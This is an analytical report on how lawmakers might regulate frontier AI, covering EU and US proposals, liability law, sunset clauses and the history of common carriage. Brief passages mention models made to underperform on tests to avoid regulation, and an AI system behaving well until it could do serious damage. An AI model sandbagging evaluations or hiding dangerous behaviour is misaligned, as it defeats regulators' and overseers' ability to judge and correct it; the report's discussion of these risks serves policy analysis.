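Lawmakers may also have trouble keeping up with AI before it transforms anything. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argued in July 2025 that nobody yet knew enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. Its drafters began by regulating deployed systems and added provisions for general-purpose models, including compute thresholds, late in the process, after those models had become the centre of the field. Developers then found that models performed better when given more computation for each answer, which a threshold for training compute does not measure. A code of practice then had to make further adjustments.

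SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, had a similar weakness. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of training at that scale would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. As costs fell below $100 million, more and more large models would have fallen outside the bill without any change to its text.

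Leicht thinks that waiting for a clear signal does not solve the problem. The same chips can run many AI methods, so investment in chips does not show which method will come next. Figures on jobs and growth arrive too late if capabilities improve suddenly.

Leicht supports more flexible rules, such as transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, but considers them too modest for the largest risks. These rules make sense under almost any method. A law could instead take effect only when AI passes a specified test, but developers might then train a model to do well on the test, or make it underperform to avoid regulation. Letting an expert panel decide when the law takes effect would create uncertainty for companies. Politicians would also get little credit for a law that did nothing for years.

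Leicht does not conclude that governments should bar themselves from acting, and welcomed the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws. But the argument for delaying comprehensive rules doesn't establish when the delay should end. If progress keeps accelerating, the technology may not settle before far more capable systems arrive, and Leicht accepts that the need for a rule may become clear only when it is too late.

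The European case also fits the binding view better than it first appears, because when the technology changed, lawmakers kept the act and added to it, an example of layering. Leicht's worry that mistakes could "calcify misguided barriers" depends on lock-in, as Ball's does.

### What would separate the two views

A law's age is poor evidence of its lasting effect, as the submarine rule showed, and some old laws survive because they still work well. A better test is to compare what happened with what would probably have happened if a different law had been chosen first.

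| What to look for | If early frameworks bind | If they are soon overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| The law that follows a disaster | Keeps the old trigger or institution | Replaces both |
| Places that made different first choices about the same technology | Still differ decades later | Converge |
| Two equally dangerous products on either side of an old trigger | Regulators treat them differently | Regulators find a way to treat them alike |
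| A technology that outgrows its legal definition | Lawmakers stretch or amend the definition | Lawmakers soon write a new framework |

Comparing places is most informative when the first choice could easily have gone the other way. A state that narrowly passed a law probably resembled one that narrowly rejected it, so a difference between them that lasts for decades is more likely to come from the law itself.

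## Three policies for AI now: borrowing, general law and building capacity first

Such a comparison takes decades, and legislators have to decide about AI before its results are known. In the American debate of 2026, they had three broad policies to choose from: borrow the design of a regulator from another industry; rely on the general law of accidents, contracts and fraud; or build up expertise first and write detailed rules later. Supporters of these policies make different guesses about how firmly an early framework binds later law.

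### Borrowing from aircraft and stockbrokers

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei writes, nobody could tell what form the worst risks from AI would take, so Anthropic asked only for transparency. Developers would publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and lawmakers could use that evidence to write better-targeted rules. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were definite enough for binding regulation, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security. Amodei borrowed the design of the new rules from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve an aircraft design before airlines may fly it.

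A month later, Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, a proposal that the Council on Foreign Relations article assesses. The two proposals differ most in the institutions they would use.

| Part | Aviation-style testing (Amodei, June) | Self-regulator like FINRA (Hassabis, July) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above a threshold | A frontier model approaching release |
| Regulated party | Developers of those models | Frontier developers, who join voluntarily at first |
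| Duties | Outside testing for four risks, strong security and prompt incident reports | Submitting models up to thirty days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities |
| Institution | A government agency, or private testers under government inspection; the government can block or reverse a release | A standards body that the industry funds and the government supervises |
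| Revision procedure | None in the essay | Membership becomes compulsory once the process has proved itself |

Amodei's four risks are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

The missing revision procedure is surprising, because Amodei explains elsewhere in the essay why one is needed. Anthropic learned from its own voluntary safety policy that a fixed list of requirements becomes outdated. Requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. Amodei accepts that legislation is much harder to change than a company's own policy.

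The proposal soon changed. Stanton reports that in the letter of November 30, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". Companies might also have to wait before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, and it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

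In less than six months, the point at which the government could step in moved back from release to training, while outside testing and the power to block stayed. This fits the idea that some parts of a template last longer than others. But Amodei only had to revise an essay. If Congress had enacted the June version, it would have needed another statute to stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it only in-house.

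Would the aviation model work for AI? Aircraft certification works partly because engineers agree on what "safe" means. Under American guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test that directly, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts, then check their calculations against millions of flights a year. When an aircraft crashes, a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates and publishes its findings.

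AI testers have no comparable standard. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, models soon reach top marks on the usual tests, and a certificate means little if the system changes after the test. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals of the same name, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology finds no accepted way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Aviation also learned from crashes that killed at most a few hundred people each, a method that is no use if the first serious AI accident is worldwide.

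The aviation model has had failures. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate that the FAA first issued in 1967, so parts of the design had to meet only the standards of earlier decades. The FAA also left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the fleet for about twenty months. The FAA was able to reverse its mistaken approval, but a regulator would find it harder to withdraw an AI model that its developer had published for download, because people would keep their copies.

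FINRA has other advantages that AI regulators would lack. It oversees more than 3,000 firms, which do similar business and keep records of their trades, so examiners can compare them. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA's own decisions. Khan counts roughly five frontier AI developers. If five companies paid equal shares to fund a similar body for AI, it would lose a fifth of its income by expelling one.

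The Council on Foreign Relations writers compare this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to avoid the problem by giving public governors a majority on its board, although their interests can shift over time. For AI, the writers would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. They also want the body to have guaranteed access to models. Companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time.

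A self-regulator may also miss problems just outside its remit. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to examine. Similarly, a body that saw AI models only in the month before release would know little about models that companies kept for internal use.

Campaigners reject self-regulation outright. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined a coalition that wrote to Senate leaders in September, asking for binding government standards that states could go beyond. Amodei also doubts that self-regulation is enough on its own, arguing that a single company that doesn't comply can endanger the public however careful the others are.

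### Testing with and without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2 keeps the compulsory test but drops the veto. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that oversight would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

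OpenAI also wants Congress to copy the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar the states from regulating the same risks. Khan's main worry is that the state laws could end before a federal replacement works. Congress can cancel them in a day, but CAISI may need years to develop its tests.

In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter policy that would ban the release of a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, would write the standards and update them regularly. Earlier in the year, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill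 that called for voluntary standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The October framework came without bill text, and an aide said that penalties were still undecided.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote on December 1 that Amodei's proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Three days later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three bills in Congress that would all let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities may grow. A revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

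ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reports that in June, without waiting for a statute, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect make this practice official. If it passes, the first American licensing system for AI may be based more on these hurried, improvised measures than on the rules for aviation or stockbroking.

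People who favour borrowing disagree about how long the first design will last. The Council on Foreign Relations recommendations, headed "Design It Once, Design It Right", predict that early choices will decide whether the body is trusted for decades or has to be rebuilt after a crisis. Amodei expects that much tougher measures will be needed later, perhaps soon, and hopes to lay the foundations for them now. His plan needs a framework that later measures can build on and partly replace. The 737 MAX gives reason to doubt this plan, since an old approval made it easier to keep adding to an old design.

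### Leaving AI to the general law

The case against special rules for a new technology has a well-known source in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, a talk that the American judge Frank Easterbrook gave at a 1996 conference on internet law. He argued that the internet made a poor subject for a separate body of law. Courts had decided plenty of cases about horse sales, people kicked by horses and the care vets gave horses, but a course on "the law of the horse" would miss the principles that connected those cases to the rest of the law. Easterbrook advised lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computers, partly because legislators are especially likely to make mistakes when a technology is changing fast.

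Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that general rules often depend on facts that nobody needed to write down. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children mostly works. Websites in the 1990s had no such way to tell, so the ban's effect online depended on how programmers had designed the software, and a government that wanted the old result had to influence that design. Lessig's argument suggests a useful way to test whether a general law still works, by asking if the new technology removes a fact that the law relied on.

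Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Easterbrook's argument to AI. One example is defamation, the law on false statements that damage a reputation. A Georgia court held in 1983 that a telephone company could be liable for a directory that mistakenly printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Liability depends on who published a false statement and whether they were at fault, so a developer could also be liable if its badly designed chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, or if the developer leaves the statement up after a warning.

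Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, has several ways to handle accidents that nobody can fully explain. Suppose a self-driving car swerves to avoid a nonexistent obstacle and hits another car. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance. They could impose strict liability, which makes the manufacturer pay without proof of fault. Or they could presume negligence and require the manufacturer to disprove it. An English court presumed negligence in 1863, in a case where a barrel of flour had fallen from a window onto a passer-by. In 2013 an American court let claims over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed, although the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the software bug with certainty.

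Dickinson also describes a newer standard from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, under which an AI system is reasonable if it causes less harm than the average for everyone doing the task, human or AI, weighted by their shares of the work. Suppose a single AI system does a share w of all driving and causes harm a per mile, while human drivers cause harm h. The system passes if a < wa + (1 − w)h, which simplifies to a < h. However much of the driving the system takes over, it only has to cause less harm per mile than the remaining human drivers. Far more capable AI would usually meet that standard very easily, and if humans had stopped doing the task, there would be no humans left to compare it with.

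Dickinson thinks fraud and contract law need even less adjustment. Some websites steer customers with buttons such as "No, thanks. I don't like saving money". These designs have a new name, "dark patterns", but fraud law and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 already cover the deceptive ones. Dickinson cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein's remark that even the Roman law of contract would serve today with a little refurbishing. The 1914 act is a statute that an agency enforces, so the case for general law leaves room for legislation as long as the text doesn't single out particular technologies.

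### Are statutes stickier than precedents?

This policy assumes that statutes get locked in for too long, while judge-made law adapts. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, count compliance staff among the people with a reason to defend an existing statute. A large state's rule may also spread to other states. California's 1975 flammability standard for furniture became in effect a national one, and manufacturers across the country added flame retardants to sofas that later proved to be a health risk. California did not drop the test that had encouraged the use of these chemicals until 2013.

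Dickinson and Frazier also warn against requirements that nobody has the expertise to check. A federal environmental impact statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, yet government auditors found little information on whether the process is worth the money. An audit of a frontier model could also be expensive and of unknown value if the agency receiving it cannot judge it.

Their argument is weaker when they treat the common law as flexible. Precedent kept the old limits on manufacturers' liability and baseball's antitrust exemption in place for decades, and the first rulings on chatbots could be just as hard to overturn. Private rules can last too. Dickinson describes how comic book publishers adopted a code in 1954 to avoid federal regulation, after Senate hearings on comics and juvenile crime. The code restricted their work for decades, although Congress never passed a law.

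The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support a related position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. Existing regulators would then have time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to restrict powerful models to a few trusted developers, because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example against cyberattacks, and collect better evidence about accidents and misuse.

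If they are right about the pace, a mistaken early rule does less harm because there is time to correct it. Their argument is strongest for cautious users such as hospitals and law firms, and weaker for attackers, who can adopt a new model without a committee's approval. The federal restrictions of June 2026 came when officials decided that some capabilities were too dangerous to release, well before most businesses had reorganised around them.

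### Losses that nobody can pay

Tort law also relies on the defendant having enough money to pay damages, though this usually goes unstated. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and its next model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. A precaution that halves the risk saves society an expected $50 billion, or 0.5 percent of $10 trillion. But the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so the precaution saves it only 0.5 percent of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion. If liability were its only concern, it would refuse to pay $3 billion for a precaution worth $50 billion to society.

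Strict liability does not close this gap, because it makes a case easier to win but does not increase what the defendant can pay. Compulsory insurance helps only as far as insurers can pay. Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of injury claims, and since 1995 the trust that took over its liabilities has paid victims a tenth or less of what their claims were worth. The asbestos damage was spread over decades and left the courts intact, but a disaster involving far more capable AI might happen much faster and damage the courts too.

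Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, so that the developer pays while it still has the money. This works only if similar, smaller accidents happen first. If an AI system behaved well until it could do serious damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to award these damages.

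Khan objects more simply that liability after a catastrophe does not undo it. Dickinson and Frazier partly accept this, since they allow targeted, temporary statutes for risks that are truly new and affect whole systems. General law therefore looks adequate for defamation, ordinary accidents and fraud, but not as the only safeguard against the largest risks. It can also work alongside a regulator. Hashim and colleagues explain that the SAFE AI Act combines a power to block models with liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties.

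### Building capacity first

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic and many safety advocates pursued policies that Amodei says "preserve optionality", including transparency laws, export controls on chips and better data on jobs. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI support a more ambitious version called radical optionality. Governments would prepare now to respond quickly to transformative AI, without adopting premature rules they might regret.

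Building capacity first makes most sense if far more capable AI may come soon, nobody yet knows which rules it will need, and mistaken rules are hard to remove. It also requires enough warning for a government to use the capacity it has built. Amodei doubts much time is left, and worries that even the more active policies of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology.

To build such capacity, OpenAI's blueprint proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Security agencies would lend staff and share data, and CAISI would get classified computers for testing models. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year. Khan expects experts to be scarcer than computing power, and notes that most of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Without rules on conflicts of interest and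 on moving between CAISI and those companies, the agency could end up sharing the industry's outlook.

Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private testers. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but with about five companies to examine, officials could do much of the testing themselves.

Building capacity first is also a kind of template, one that starts with an institution and leaves the trigger and duties for later. CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up after President Biden's executive order of 2023. The institute outlasted the order, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and gave it a mission more focused on security and competitiveness. All three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would put their new regulator in the Commerce Department, though there were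 other candidates, such as the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. The earlier decision to put a small research body in Commerce has probably influenced where the bills would place a much more powerful one.

The tests such a body develops could matter even more. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous, and that this influence could outlast the statute. OpenAI wants CAISI to write the methods with developers, using measurements the developers supply. Even if Congress passed a neutral law years later, the industry could already have settled much of its content.

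Building capacity first is still easier to correct than detailed regulation, since an agency can drop a bad test more easily than Congress can repeal a bad legal duty. But it postpones only some commitments, and the government makes others from the start. For instance, a government that gives the work to security experts will learn more about cyberattacks and biological weapons than about fraud or lost jobs, and its later laws are likely to reflect what it knows.

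### Laws with an expiry date

Legislators who do not want to wait can write a law that is easier to change. Dickinson and Frazier recommend three devices. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so its supporters have to show that it works. A sunrise clause delays a law until certain conditions hold, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. Retrospective review requires somebody to check the law's results later. To keep the review from becoming a formality, the statute should name the reviewer, the measures of success, and the findings that would lead to revision or repeal.

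OpenAI's blueprint contains something close to a sunrise clause, because the compulsory evaluations would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise. That protects developers from an incompetent regulator, but it also lets opponents stop the law easily by underfunding the agency. The SAFE AI Act uses fixed dates instead. The power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is progressing.

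Another option is to let an agency update the definitions. The European Commission can amend the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without new legislation, whereas under California's SB 53 a state department recommends changes each year and the legislature decides. An American federal agency with the Commission's power would still have to follow the usual rule-making procedure. Khan defends that procedure because it lets the public see who is asking for a change, but it is slow. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report.

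Sunset clauses have the longest record, and legislatures usually renew what is due to expire. Colorado passed the first general sunset law for state agencies in 1976, and 36 states had one within a few years. About a dozen had repealed or suspended theirs by 1990, in part because the reviews took so much work. In Texas, which kept its law, roughly four in five reviews have ended with the agency continuing, often with changes. If an AI statute with a five-year sunset had the same four-in-five chance of renewal at each deadline, it would have about an even chance of surviving the first three (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) and lasting at least twenty years.

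Texas reviews agencies, and Congress may treat controversial duties differently when they come up for renewal. In 2001 Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two lapsed only in 2020. The 1994 federal ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended after ten years because Congress did not renew it. A sunset clause seems to have the most effect when a law has strong opponents, because they only have to block its renewal instead of finding the votes to repeal it.

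Frontier AI law is likely to have such opponents. Congress offers many chances to stop a bill, which normally protects an existing statute from repeal but would make an expiring one harder to renew. A short sunset would also weaken the law before it ended, since companies would have less reason to hire auditors or redesign their training for a rule that might be gone in two years.

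## Common carriage from railways to broadband

Common carriage, a legal duty that has never needed renewal, requires carriers to serve all comers on just, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. American law has applied it to railways, telegraphs, telephones and, for a few years, broadband internet access. Congress kept much of the wording while the technology, the regulator and the economics changed, so the history is a good test of whether a legal category can outlast the technology it was written for.

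### From inns to telephones

English courts have imposed a duty to serve on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, according to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026). A traveller who reached an inn at night often had nowhere else to go. Ferry owners usually held the only right to carry people over a crossing, and in return they had to keep a sound boat and charge a reasonable toll. In 1701 Chief Justice Holt listed some tradesmen whom customers could sue for refusing service: a farrier who would not shoe a horse, an innkeeper who turned away a guest although he had room, and a carrier who refused goods although his wagon was not full. The duty had limits even then, since a full inn could turn guests away.

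American farmers depended on railways in much the same way, because many had only one line within reach. Several states set maximum rates in the 1870s, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. Congress filled the gap a year later, after more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years, according to vLex's *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*. The *Interstate Commerce Act* restated the common-law duty for railways and created a five-member commission to apply it. Railways had to display their rates in large type at every depot and give ten days' notice before raising them.

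The commission could at first condemn a rate but not set one, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1897. Congress added powers over prices in stages, and by 1910 the commission could suspend a proposed increase until the railway showed it was reasonable. The act of that year also put telegraph, telephone and cable companies under the railway commission, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mann-Elkins Act 36 Stat. 539 (1910)*. Telephone companies therefore came under the railway rules just as the price controls were becoming strict.

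In 1934 Congress passed the Communications Act, which moved the regulation of telephones and telegraphs to a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Congress copied much of Title II, the act's part on common carriers, from the railway law. Title II is still in force, in Title 47 of the U.S. Code.

| Subject | Railways, 1887 | Telephones and telegraphs, 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Charges "shall be reasonable and just" | Charges "shall be just and reasonable" |
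| Unequal treatment | "unjust discrimination" | "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" |
| What to compare | "a like and contemporaneous service" | "like communication service" |
| Favouritism | "any undue or unreasonable preference or advantage to any particular person" | "any undue or unreasonable preference or advantage to any particular person" |

By 1910, Congress had changed "reasonable and just" to "just and reasonable" in the railway act, as the amended text in Chest of Books' *The Interstate Commerce Act* shows. The amended act also let telegraph companies sort messages into classes and charge a different price for each. That provision is still law, and its classes include "repeated" and "unrepeated" messages. The receiving office sent a repeated message back so that the sending office could check it for errors.

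Courts still decide cases using some of the copied phrases. Long-distance companies had to pay payphone owners 24 cents for each call a customer made without coins, and the FCC treated a refusal to pay as an "unjust or unreasonable" practice. In *Global Crossing v. Metrophones* (2007), the Supreme Court agreed, noting that Congress had taken this language from the 1887 act.

### Computers on the telephone network

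By the 1960s companies were selling computing over telephone lines, and the FCC had to decide whether the computing was common carriage too. In a 1980 decision known as *Computer II*, it divided services in two. A basic service only moved a customer's information from one place to another, as a telephone call does. An enhanced service did anything more, even just letting the customer interact with stored information, as voicemail does. The FCC kept basic services under Title II and left enhanced services largely unregulated.

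The Telecommunications Act of 1996 wrote this division into law under new names. A "telecommunications service" transmits information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers a capability for any of eight activities, including storing, processing and retrieving information. Only a telecommunications service makes its provider a common carrier. Linebaugh explains in the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) that the two categories are mutually exclusive. A regulator therefore cannot put a service halfway between them.

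The distinction between telecommunications services and information services was workable while people reached the internet by dial-up, because the telephone company carried the call and usually a different company connected the caller to the internet. Broadband combined the two jobs. In 1998 the FCC classified high-speed transmission over telephone lines as a telecommunications service, but in 2002 it classified internet access over cable as an information service. Households could then buy nearly the same product from two companies subject to different rules.

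The Supreme Court upheld the cable decision in *Brand X* (2005). The parties disputed what a cable company "offers". The majority accepted the FCC's view that customers bought internet access as a single finished product that included transmission. Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared this to a pizzeria that denies offering delivery but will bake a pizza and bring it to the customer's house. Later that year the FCC also classified internet access over telephone lines as an information service.

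### Three reversals and a ruling

Net neutrality means that a broadband company may not block, slow or favour particular websites and services. The FCC tried to require it in 2010 without changing how it classified broadband. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the main rules because they treated broadband companies as common carriers when the FCC had not classified them that way. Supporters of net neutrality then needed the FCC to classify broadband as a common carrier service, and the policy dispute centred on that classification.

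| FCC decision | Broadband's category | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Telecommunications service | Upheld the decision in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information service | Upheld most of the decision in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications service | Suspended the decision in August 2024 and struck it down in January 2025 |

The courts could uphold opposite readings of the same words because of *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen another. An agency could also change its interpretation if it explained why, and the FCC did so whenever the presidency changed parties.

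The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, two months after the FCC's latest reversal. Judges now have to find the best reading of a statute themselves. The Sixth Circuit did so for broadband in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), relying on the word "capability". A broadband company gives customers the capability to retrieve Netflix's films and Amazon's catalogue, even though it does not make the films or store the catalogue, and the statute's definition of an information service includes a capability for retrieving information.

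The FCC objected that people can also retrieve information by telephone, by calling someone who knows it, so this reading would make even telephone companies information services. The judges replied that the statute refers to information in some recorded form, while a telephone only transmits what a speaker creates during the call. This distinction is a fine one, since the telephone network now carries speech as digital data.

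The judges gave the history as much weight as the text. Quoting an earlier case, they wrote that when Congress borrows an established legal idea, it "brings the old soil with it". They therefore interpreted the 1996 definitions in light of the 1980 decision about computers on telephone lines. This canon of interpretation supports the binding view, because courts that follow it carry over an older framework's assumptions along with its words.

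The ruling also changed how the template can be revised. Between 2015 and 2024, three votes on a five-member commission could move broadband from one category to the other. A change now probably requires an act of Congress or a different reading from another court. In March 2025 the full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to Law360's litigation log, *In re*. In August four advocacy groups announced that they would not ask the Supreme Court to take it (Free Press, *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review*, 2025). One of their lawyers expected to raise the issue in a future case, because the ruling conflicts with those of two other appeals courts (Broadband Breakfast, *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now*, 2025).

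Carrier law still matters for telephone service. Bode reports in *brendan carr*, a collection of Techdirt posts about the FCC's chairman, that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, which had sought to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations. The FCC had relied on a privacy duty that the Communications Act imposes on telecommunications carriers.

### What lasted

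Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission at the end of 1995 and gave its remaining work to a smaller Surface Transportation Board. Five weeks later President Clinton signed the Telecommunications Act, which left the railway commission's old phrases in place for telephones. The phrases thus remained in law after the agency that first applied them was gone, whereas the steamboat inspectors' work continued under new rules.

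Price control did not last. For decades the FCC supervised telephone companies' profits and required them to file their rates in advance. It began to favour competition in the 1970s and tried to excuse smaller companies from filing, but in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the power to "modify" the filing requirement did not allow the FCC to drop it. Congress had to intervene, and the 1996 act let the FCC stop enforcing parts of Title II, a power the FCC used heavily. Even the net neutrality orders of 2015 and 2024, which put broadband under Title II, left out rate regulation. The government said that the 2024 order waived "the bulk" of Title II's requirements.

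A phrase like "just and reasonable" can last because it is so vague, so its survival may be weak evidence that the regulation itself carried over. The railway commission used it to fix prices, and the FCC later used the same words while leaving prices to the market. Congress could copy the phrase from one industry to the next without committing itself to much.

The choice between two categories is stronger evidence because it decided who won. In both 2014 and 2025, judges struck down net neutrality rules because of how the law classified broadband, without deciding whether the rules were good policy. Despite the reversals, the 1998 view of internet access prevailed most of the time. When the Sixth Circuit suspended the 2024 order, Chief Judge Sutton wrote that the FCC had treated broadband companies as carriers in only three of the previous 28 years.

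The European Union offers a rough comparison. Its 2002 framework defined communications services as those that consisted mainly of conveying signals, and it counted internet access among them. The EU adopted net neutrality rules in 2015 and kept them throughout the American reversals. The definition may partly explain this stability, but European politicians may also have wanted such rules more than American politicians did.

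Other facts favour the opposing view. Cable and telephone companies sold similar internet access under different rules for only a few years before the FCC treated them alike. California passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022. Linebaugh explains that the FCC probably cannot override such laws, because an agency may not displace state rules in an area where it has no authority. Californians therefore have much the same protection as the federal rules would have given them.

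On balance, the case supports a limited form of the binding view. The old categories determined which institution could act and which arguments won in court for decades after the network they were based on had changed. They had less effect on what companies had to do. Congress could also have ended the dispute at any time, and members introduced bills on both sides, but none passed.

### AI under the telephone categories

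The 1996 definitions already affect AI. In the Sixth Circuit case, everyone agreed that online services are information services, and the FCC's list of examples included cloud computing and machine learning. The FCC therefore cannot make an AI developer a common carrier under the existing act unless a court separates some part of the service that only transmits data.

The same classification has also hindered people who want less AI regulation. In 2025 the FCC asked whether state AI laws might obstruct telecommunications services, a possible first step towards overriding them. A group of state attorneys general replied that the FCC has no authority to regulate information services like AI, and so cannot override state laws on it (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*). In December an executive order envisaged federal reporting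 and disclosure standards that would override state ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found the legal basis for these standards unclear, for the same reason. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had welcomed the January ruling that limited the agency's power over broadband, but the ruling's reasoning also weakened the agency's claim to authority over AI.

AI may fit neither of the 1996 categories. An information service has to reach its users "via telecommunications". If broadband is an information service, an application that travels over broadband arguably doesn't meet that condition. Harold Feld, a telecommunications lawyer, makes this point in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Congress wrote the categories on the assumption that other services would run over telephone lines, and courts may have to decide what the words mean for services that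 don't.

### AI models as carriers

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a new statute that reuses the language of common carriage law. Their draft would bar the provider of a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which other companies build applications, from engaging in "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. It would also ban "any undue or unreasonable preference or advantage to any particular person", a phrase that Congress wrote for railways in 1887. They note in a footnote that they modelled the clause on the Communications Act. They leave open which agency would enforce these duties. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, by contrast, was set up with few duties.

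Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant relied on Anthropic's Claude models. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic gave the start-up less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some of those models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. The OpenAI purchase never went through.

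Railway law could support either side in that case. If Windsurf was like a farmer shipping grain, Anthropic would have had to serve it on the same terms as anyone else. But the 1887 act did not require a railway to "give the use of its tracks or terminal facilities" to a competing carrier, and Anthropic could argue that Windsurf was a competitor. The 1996 act is closer to what Ramzanali and Rajan want, because it made local telephone companies open their networks to rivals.

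Windsurf also had more alternatives than a farmer beside a single railway line, since it offered its users more than twenty models from several companies. Ramzanali and Rajan report that Anthropic took 40 percent of business spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, whereas OpenAI had held half the market two years earlier. They argue that even a series of temporary monopolies can ruin the start-ups that depend on each one. They add that one company's lead might last if models become better than people at improving models.

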